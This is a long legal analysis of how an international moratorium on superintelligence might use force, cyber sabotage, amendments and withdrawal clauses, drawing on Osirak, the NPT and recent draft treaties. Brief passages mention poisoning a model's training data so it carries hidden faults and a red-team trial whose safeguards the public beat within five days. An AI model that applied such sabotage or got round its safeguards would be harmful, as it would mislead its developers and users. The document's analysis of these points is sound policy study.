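Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a party take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The party may sabotage the work by cyber operations, seize chips, disable facilities or destroy AI hardware by military action. Except in emergencies, force is a last resort after sanctions and similar pressure. The party may not use the threat as a pretext for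 taking territory or changing a government, and it must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop.

Each party decides for itself whether to attack. The Executive Council may recommend an attack, but a party doesn't need its approval. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines they propose will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, though they concede that no agreement can stop a government from acting alone. A state that thinks another party has misused Article XII can complain to the Council, where the United States and China again have vetoes.

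The conditions for using force are also looser than they look. The drafts' presumption about unauthorised training means that an attacker would not have to prove that the target was aiming at superintelligence. The drafts also require force to be "necessary and proportionate to prevent such activities", which limits the attack to what is needed to stop the activities but does not weigh it against the danger they pose. Read literally, this could allow an air strike on a hospital that had trained an oversized model. A court would probably reject that reading, but the drafters could easily rule it out in the text.

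"Credible evidence" is a low standard for bombing a building. Suppose intelligence agencies examine 200 suspicious sites, of which ten host forbidden runs. If their methods flag 90% of the guilty sites and 5% of the innocent ones, they will flag on average

10 × 0.9 = 9 guilty sites and 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 innocent ones

More than half of the flagged sites would not be hosting a forbidden training run. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that US officials linked to nerve gas, and the evidence later looked weak. The treaty could require inspectors to seek entry before any use of force, since the other parties would learn more from a refusal than from another satellite image.

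### Deterrence without a treaty

Even without an agreement, states might also threaten each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Fujimoto and Benz summarise it as a regime in which rivals respond to one state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with models to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threat might be enough to make each government restrain its own developers, which would stall progress without cooperation.

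Hendrycks and his co-authors deny advocating attacks. They compare their paper to Cold War studies of mutual assured destruction, which described nuclear deterrence without recommending nuclear war. The denial is fair, but *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests ways to build a stable deterrence regime, so it is partly a recommendation.

The nuclear comparison has a legal weakness. A nuclear power usually threatens to retaliate after an attack, when the Charter allows self-defence, but under MAIM a state threatens to act before anyone has attacked it. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids the threat of force as well as its use, and in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons the ICJ said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A public warning that a country would bomb any rival data centre training a superintelligence would therefore probably itself violate the Charter, though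 a warning that it would disrupt the software might not.

Under MAIM, states also have to guess which training runs would provoke sabotage. They would have a much clearer idea under a treaty with a compute threshold, even if they still disagreed about how to count the operations.

### Is a training run an armed attack?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the ICJ reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest forms of force. A training run adjusts numbers on computers inside the developer's own country, so it is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The Court also found that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. A moratorium treaty would create such a rule for its parties, but breaching the treaty would not be an armed attack.

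A state that wanted to strike first would have to rely on anticipatory self-defence. The classic statement of the doctrine comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that such an act requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time for deliberation. Many governments accept a right to act against an imminent attack, though others read Article 51 as requiring that the attack has begun. Few accept preventive force against a danger that has not yet developed.

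The permissive view relies on a broader idea of imminence. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states should consider the probability and scale of an attack, and whether they will have another chance to stop it with less harm. Britain and Australia have endorsed his approach. On this view, a government may have to act during training because nobody could stop a finished superintelligence. Supporters could add that in 1996 the ICJ could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. They might argue that if the law does not rule out nuclear weapons in such a case, it should not rule out destroying chips.

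The restrictive view is stronger under present law. Bethlehem's factors help to decide when a state may respond to an expected armed attack, but someone must still be planning one. A developer that accidentally loses control of its model has not attacked anyone, however many people die. The nuclear opinion concerned the weapons a state might use in self-defence and did not remove the need for an armed attack. A broader right to use force could also be abused, because a government could call any rival's large data centre a threat to human survival.

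The case for allowing force is stronger if a government plans to use its AI to disarm a rival, because the government then has a hostile intention and the training run might be a late step in preparing an attack. Wanting to keep another state from getting ahead, which is one of the motives behind MAIM, is not enough to justify force. The legal argument is therefore weakest for loss of control, which involves no hostile intention but is the danger that most worries advocates of a moratorium.

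Grimal and Pollard (2022) would permit force in more cases than most lawyers would. They argue that a defending state's use of AI would change how necessity and last resort apply, so that some pre-emptive strikes would count as anticipatory. This argument would support a strike on a training run only if the defender's AI could predict what a superintelligence would do, and many supporters of a moratorium think nobody can.

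Private developers complicate the matter further. The United States and some other governments claim a right to attack armed groups on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, as the United States did in Syria in 2014. Terranova (2023) suggests dropping "unable", so that a government that had honestly tried and failed to stop a group would keep the Charter's protection against the use of force. Even with "unable" included, the doctrine requires an actual or imminent attack by the group, so it doesn't cover a company that is only training a model.

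### Can necessity excuse an attack?

Necessity is a separate defence in the law of state responsibility. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and doing so does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that had run aground off Cornwall, to burn the oil leaking from it. The Commission treated the bombing as a good example of necessity.

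Using force against a foreign data centre is harder to excuse as necessity than using it against an abandoned wreck at sea. Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not set aside, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression as one. Some argue that the peremptory part of the ban does not cover a very small use of force. That argument might excuse a brief raid to disconnect a cable, but it would be a poor defence for an air strike.

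### Osirak

The closest precedent is Israel's bombing on 7 June 1981 of Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said that Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons and use them against it. It also said it had to act before the reactor contained nuclear fuel, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

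Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and the IAEA had not found it in breach. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council also called the attack a serious threat to the whole inspection system and recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme. It said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

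The United States voted in favour, but explained that it objected because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which leaves open whether it would still have objected if Israel had. In 2007 Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria, and very few governments protested. Silence is weak evidence of a new legal rule, especially when a government may just be glad that someone else took the risk.

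The Osirak strike differs from an attack on a data centre in several ways, some of which make the attack easier to justify and others harder. Two differences make it somewhat easier. Iraq was complying with its safeguards agreement as far as the inspectors could tell, whereas a party conducting a forbidden run would be breaking the moratorium. Osirak was also probably years away from producing material for a bomb, while a training run may finish in a month, leaving little time for diplomacy.

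When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, it could point to a hostile state that might use a weapon against it, but a training run may threaten everyone without being aimed at anyone. An attack on a training run is also less likely to work, because a developer can store copies of a partly trained model in several places and continue on other chips, whereas Iraq could not copy its reactor. Even the Osirak attack may not have worked. Iraq moved to a secret weapons programme afterwards, and historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq more determined to build one.

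Using force to defend a moratorium that depends on inspection could also deprive the parties of their best source of information about what the other side does next, as the attacks on Iran in June 2025 show. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June and claimed collective self-defence. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

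### Malware instead of missiles

The legal status of sabotage depends on its effects, so destroying a data centre is a use of force whether the attacker uses missiles or malware. The Stuxnet malware wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. The *Tallinn Manual* on cyber operations records agreement among experts that this was a use of force, but disagreement about whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack.

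An operation that only interrupts a training run would probably not count as a use of force, though some governments set a lower threshold than others. It could still violate the host state's sovereignty or the rule against intervention. If the host state is a party to the moratorium and has broken it, the other parties could try to justify the interruption as a countermeasure. Locking the operators out for a week would be easier to defend than deleting the model, because a lockout can be reversed. Poisoning the training data is probably the worst choice, because the developer might not notice and then use a model with hidden faults.

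Against a non-party, the attacker would probably have to plead necessity instead. That plea is more plausible for a non-forcible operation than for bombing, because a non-forcible operation does not violate the ban on force. The attacker would still have to show a grave and imminent peril. When Hungary pleaded necessity in its dispute over the Danube dams, the ICJ accepted that a distant peril can be imminent, but only if it is already clearly certain and inevitable. Experts disagree too much about the risk of extinction from AI for it to meet that standard today.

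Cyber sabotage can also lead to conventional war. *Internet Attacks*, a paper on American rules of engagement, claims that the United States could lawfully respond with military force if a foreign state used computer viruses to destroy or significantly damage the New York Stock Exchange. If that is right, the United States might also have a legal basis for using force against a government that destroyed an American data centre in the same way.

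Once states are fighting, the law of armed conflict limits what they may attack. A commercial data centre is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. It does not become a military objective just because a treaty forbids the model it is training. *Internet Attacks* points out that armed forces use much of a modern society's civilian infrastructure, which can make that infrastructure a lawful target. Just Security's *AI & Emerging Technology* section lists an analysis of how Russia and Ukraine have justified treating data centres as military objectives.

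The MIRI draft's protection for civilians is too loose. It calls for parties to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", but the law of armed conflict forbids any attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. No treaty between two governments can remove that protection from the people who work in the targeted building or the patients whose hospital depends on its servers.

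### Can a state agree in advance to an attack?

The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It tries to settle the problem through the parties' consent. They would promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or respond with reprisals or sanctions. They would also agree that actions meeting the article's requirements are neither aggression nor a justification for force.

Consent can make foreign force lawful, as when French troops fought in Mali in 2013 at its government's request. But a government hosting a secret training run will object to an attack, even if an earlier government signed a treaty allowing it. On the permissive view, a state can bind itself by consenting in advance, and force within the terms of that consent does not violate the ban on force. On the restrictive view, consent must exist when the force is used, and a treaty that permits an attack over the target's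 objection is void because it conflicts with a peremptory norm. The UN Charter's priority over other treaties is a further obstacle to relying on advance consent.

One precedent that suggests caution is the 1960 treaty guaranteeing the independence of Cyprus, in which Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to "take action" to restore the agreed constitutional order. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Cyprus has long argued that the clause does not permit force and would be invalid if it did. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention but did not rule on what the clause meant.

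The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a clearer right to intervene in a member state against genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi. Burundi's president threatened to fight it, and African leaders dropped the plan the next month. So a treaty can contain such a clause for years without anyone being willing to use it against a government that resists.

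Consent to narrower measures would be more secure, because a party would find it harder to claim that it had never agreed to something so specific. Under agreements from 2004, the United States may board Liberian or Panamanian ships suspected of carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction if Liberia or Panama does not answer a request within two hours. Negotiators could adopt a similar rule for ships suspected of smuggling AI chips. They could also let an independent panel order a remote shutdown or the removal of chips from a named facility, so that nobody would have to bomb it.

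None of this binds a state that never joined. The drafts extend Protective Actions to non-parties anyway, and the book version also extends them to states that have withdrawn. To use force lawfully against those states, the parties would need a valid claim of self-defence or authorisation from the Security Council.

### Authorisation by the Security Council

The Security Council can authorise force under Article 42 of the Charter to maintain or restore international peace. It need only find a threat to the peace, not an armed attack. *Internet Attacks* gives the example of a blockade, which is normally unlawful when a state imposes it alone but lawful when the Council authorises it. The Council could similarly permit states to intercept chip shipments or disable a data centre. Council authorisation is the safest legal basis for action against a non-party, but any permanent member could veto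 an operation on its own territory.

The Council could in theory authorise force in advance, to be used if a country trained a model above the limit and refused inspectors. It would have to specify who decides whether those conditions are met. In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that Council resolutions from 1990, 1991 and 2002 together authorised them to invade Iraq without a new vote. Most governments and international lawyers rejected that reading, but the invasion went ahead.

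## How would a moratorium be changed or ended?

Few governments would agree to a moratorium without knowing what could release them from it. The parties might change the compute threshold, they might end the moratorium because it had achieved its purpose, or one state might leave while the others continued. A treaty needs a separate rule for each event. The 2025 drafts have detailed rules on changing the threshold and on leaving early, but none for deciding when the moratorium has achieved its purpose.

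### Moving the limit

A fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so the parties would have to lower it regularly. An ordinary amendment, which each state must ratify, is probably too slow. Scher and colleagues note that states have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or the Outer Space Treaty, and have relied on review conferences and new agreements instead.

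Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. Negotiators like it because changes that need explicit acceptance can stall. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two thirds of the parties to accept each amendment, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 entered into force. Under the 1974 convention, changes to most technical rules take effect after at least 18 months unless objections come from either more than a third of the parties or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects is not bound by the change.

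The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* has a much stricter rule for amending its articles. An amendment recommended by the Executive Council passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so a single state can block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for technical changes. Even under that rule, adding the Novichok nerve agents to the most strictly controlled chemicals took about 20 months from the first proposal in October 2018.

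A technical body can act within days. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a delay of *t* years multiplies the value of a run at the old limit by 3*ᵗ*:

| Method | Example | Delay after adoption or proposal | The old limit is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification | The 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol | 2.2 years | 11 times as much |
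| Tacit acceptance, with a share of parties able to block | Safety at sea | At least 1.5 years | 5 times as much |
| Tacit acceptance, with any party able to block | If Anyone Builds It | 90 days | 1.3 times as much |
| Decision by a technical body | Emergency changes in the 2025 drafts | Days | About the same |

The faster methods take decisions away from national parliaments. The proposal by Scher and colleagues goes furthest, because its Executive Council could amend even the main text by consensus. The United States and China could change a duty that Brazil's parliament had approved, while Brazil could only send the Council recommendations.

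Negotiators could reduce this problem by writing a schedule into the treaty, for example one that divides the limit by three every year. Parliaments would approve all the reductions at once, and the technical body would handle only departures from the schedule. But the schedule could turn out to be wrong. If the compute needed fell by only half each year, the schedule would cut the limit 81-fold over four years when a 16-fold cut would have been enough.

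The 2025 drafts also use the same procedure to raise and lower the limit. In the book draft, a Council majority could apparently raise the limit to 10³⁰ FLOP and so end the moratorium without an amendment. A party could object that this is a "fundamental revision" of the article's purpose, which does require an amendment, but the draft doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as one. Scher and colleagues are right that requiring consensus protects their threshold from short-term pressure to relax it, but keeping a lower limit in place takes the same consensus. It would be safer to let a simple majority lower the limit and require a much larger majority to raise it.

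### If the treaty has no exit clause

The Vienna Convention provides default rules for a treaty that doesn't say how it ends. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave, as the treaty provides or whenever all the parties consent. If the treaty has no clause on termination or withdrawal, Article 56 bars a state from leaving on its own unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state leaving under either exception must give 12 months' notice.

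*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) describes Article 56 as an uneasy compromise. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared proposals for the International Law Commission, had wanted to list the kinds of treaty that states could and could not leave. His 1963 draft put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. Helfer does not discuss AI, but a moratorium resembles a disarmament treaty closely enough that a court would probably not let a party leave if the treaty had no exit clause.

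In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The Human Rights Committee concluded that states could not withdraw from the Covenant. The UN Secretary-General took the view that North Korea could leave only if all the other parties consented, and Denmark refused. North Korea submitted an overdue report under the Covenant in 2000, so it seems to have accepted that it was still a party.

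It would be harder to get states to join a moratorium treaty that nobody can leave, though advocates might like one. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that exit clauses attract members, especially clauses with long notice periods, because a government knows it can leave if the others do and will be warned before they go. But states do sometimes accept treaties without exit clauses. Helfer reports that Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found none in more than half of the security agreements in a random sample of treaties.

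### When is it safe to stop?

The most detailed study of how a moratorium might end is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) by Lennart Finke, a technical governance researcher and not an international lawyer. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have accepted a cap on training compute, while some weaker developers remain outside. He also assumes that the parties cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

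Finke surveyed nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mainly set out how a single state can leave. Some had an expiry date, such as the 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, which was to last 15 years, but a fixed date does not depend on whether the danger has passed. The lack of such criteria is unsurprising, since nobody expected more research to make biological weapons safe. A halt meant to last until scientists can build superintelligence safely needs criteria for when to end it, which arms control treaties have rarely needed.

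He distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which allows the parties to raise the compute limit, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement. He expects a series of gradual increases. That would avoid some of the rush when a halt ends, because the parties could study the new models before allowing larger ones. If they raised a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP tenfold every six months, they would reach 10²⁷ after 18 months. (Finke treats relaxation conditions as a kind of treaty reservation. A lawyer would not, because a reservation is a statement by which one state excludes or modifies a term for itself when it joins.)

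A good condition should do well on four tests:

- **Accuracy:** it reflects whether the risks really have fallen, even if companies try to meet it on paper or opponents try to keep the halt going.
- **Verifiability:** the parties can tell whether somebody has met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** it leaves each state a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

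Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war, and also expect large economic gains from it. Governments that were less afraid would give more weight to the other three tests. He then grades seven options:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
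|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

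He does not turn the grades into scores, but a rough calculation shows how they fit his ranking. Count high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and weight the tests 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order. Preparedness then scores

4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 23

out of 30, ahead of the absence of incidents with 21 and a fixed time limit with 19. The weights are invented, and a government that cared most about verifiability could easily reverse the order.

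An absence of incidents has some appeal as a condition for ending the moratorium because governments could count incidents. However, someone who wanted to keep the moratorium could stage one, and a safe record with small models is poor evidence about larger ones. A global project, another possible condition, could let companies stop racing each other. But if a particular state had to join, it could keep the moratorium in force by staying out.

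Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI. The parties could appoint a council of experts to judge whether enough progress had been made. He expects problems if the council had to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, because governments might weigh the risks differently or be more or less cautious than the experts. The council could instead judge solutions to a list of specific problems, such as proving mathematically that a model meets a safety requirement.

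Even specific tests can mislead. Finke describes a trial in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had used the first trial as its condition for relaxing its limit would have relaxed it too early.

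### Five years, then new conditions

Finke recommends leaving the conditions for relaxing the training limit open at first. The limit would apply from the start, and the agreement would run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on these after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke's model is the 1985 ozone convention, which started research before states had agreed on limits, but under Finke's proposal states would accept the limit first and agree later on how to relax it.

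A five-year term is sensible because nobody can yet write a good safety test for a kind of AI that doesn't exist. Governments would also find five years easier to accept than the indefinite halt in the 2025 drafts. But Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough, and want to allow for decades.

The main legal weakness is deadlock. Finke does not make clear what happens if some parties want to extend the agreement and others want to end it. If the agreement expired, a state that wanted to resume training would only have to refuse every proposal. Under the 2025 drafts, which have no end date, a deadlock favors whoever wants the halt to continue. New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, shows the danger of a fixed term. It allowed only one extension, and it expired in February 2026 without a treaty to replace it.

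The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) handled this better. It was to run for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Neither the United States nor China would be happy to let a majority extend a limit on its own AI industry. Finke suggests that a designated group of parties could decide instead, which in practice would probably mean those two countries.

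Five years is also a long time to keep a compute cap fixed, and Finke accepts that a cap alone will not pause AI development. His proposal therefore needs a way to lower the cap as well as conditions for raising it.

### How much notice should a state give?

Finke would let a party leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He gives the example of a non-party, far behind the leaders, that has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice at once could resume training when the non-party was ready to start.

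That calculation allows no time for intelligence services to discover the building site. If they needed two months to notice it, the party would not be free to train until two months after its rival. A shorter notice period would fix this, but it would make the treaty less useful to everyone else. Helfer explains that notice periods discourage states from leaving and immediately doing what the treaty forbade, because all their obligations continue until the period ends.

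A leading AI power that withdrew from the moratorium could train a model in its existing data centres, so the other parties could not count on the time it takes to build a new one. With 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. The other parties would have a little under five months between the notice of withdrawal and the finished model to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare to withdraw themselves.

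Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed, and Helfer gives 12 and 6 months as the most common. Arms control treaties are often quicker:

| Agreement | Notice | Must the state cite extraordinary events? | Has a party used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Yes | North Korea, but others dispute it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Yes | No |
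| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Yes | No |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Yes | – |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | Yes | The United States, 2002 |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after the first three | No | The United States, twice |
| The 2025 AI drafts | 12 months | Yes | – |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | No | Japan, 1934 |

(Finke's survey gives six months for the NPT, but its Article X requires three.)

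He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, partly because he considers the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 relatively successful. That treaty is an odd example, because any party could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, with the end of 1936 as the earliest possible date. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended at the end of 1936.

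### Would a breakthrough or a rival release the parties?

A state that could not wait, or whose treaty had no exit clause, might invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The article applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

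Courts apply the rule on changed circumstances strictly. In 1973 the ICJ rejected Iceland's argument that changes in fishing had released it from an agreement to take disputes with Britain to the Court. Hungary later argued that politics, the economy and environmental knowledge had all changed since it signed a treaty on the Danube dams in 1977. The Court replied in 1997 that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen and that such a plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

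A breakthrough in algorithms would almost certainly fail the test. The drafts include procedures for lowering the threshold because the drafters expect such breakthroughs. A party's duty to refrain from training above the limit would also stay the same, even if the limit had become less useful.

A breakthrough in safety would make a slightly better case, because the danger was probably an essential basis of the parties' consent. But all the parties would have hoped for such a breakthrough, and it would make the ban pointless without making it more burdensome. So they would have to end the treaty by agreement or through its own procedures.

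Finke thinks Article 62 is most likely to apply if a non-party has a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. Such an advance could change a country's security enormously, so the argument is stronger than it is for a breakthrough. It would still probably fail under the 2025 drafts, because their export controls and other measures for dealing with non-parties clearly show that the problem was foreseen. Negotiators could strengthen the argument by stating in the treaty that the parties consent only as long as no outsider can train frontier models. It would be simpler to let parties withdraw if an outsider gains that ability. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states used the exit clause of the convention banning landmines because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Using the clause meant they did not have to prove a fundamental change of circumstances.

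### Two withdrawals

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Either side could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had jeopardised its supreme interests. In December 2001 President Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal. He said the treaty made it harder for the United States to protect its people against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states, which were not parties to it.

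Russia called the decision a mistake but didn't claim that it was illegal. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, another nuclear arms agreement. An American president could use the same wording to leave an AI moratorium, citing a data centre in a third country, and no court would be likely to overrule him. Helfer notes that such clauses generally let the departing state judge for itself whether the events qualify. If the United States and China were the only parties, either could end the whole agreement this way.

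North Korea's withdrawal was messier. In March 1993, after IAEA inspectors asked to see two suspicious sites, it gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained.

North Korea probably had to give a new notice of withdrawal. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke its notice before it takes effect, but nothing in the Convention lets a state keep an almost expired notice in reserve for ten years. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. In 2003 the chairman of an NPT meeting kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that the parties would not have to decide whether the country was still a member.

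The legal dispute did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. An AI treaty should at least provide that a state which suspends its notice of withdrawal must start the full notice period again, and that no state can use withdrawal to avoid an inspection already under way.

### Leaving without the chips

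The 2025 drafts try to make withdrawal safe for the other parties. During the 12-month notice period, the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It can still face the sabotage and military action that the drafts allow against non-parties. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

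The duty to give up the chips is legally sound, because a party owes it while it is still a party. Helfer points out that a state remains responsible for any breach during the notice period, even after it leaves. But a country that wanted to leave so that it could catch up with a rival would probably keep the chips and accept the breach, or break the treaty in secret without giving notice.

Scher and colleagues suggest stronger safeguards for parties that worry about withdrawal. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's clusters, or the parties could keep important clusters in third countries. Either measure would make leaving far less attractive, but a government that accepted the switches would have to trust that nobody would use them during an unrelated crisis.

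The clause is hardest to defend as applied to smaller parties under the November draft. For example, if the United States and China amended the agreement against India's wishes, India could avoid the new duties only by giving up the chips that run its existing AI services.

A milder version would let a departing state keep its chips, but all those acquired under the treaty would stay subject to monitoring and the training limit for a fixed number of years after withdrawal. The Energy Charter Treaty similarly continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws (Huikuri 2023). To exceed the training limit during that period, the departing state would need new hardware, which the remaining parties could refuse to sell it.
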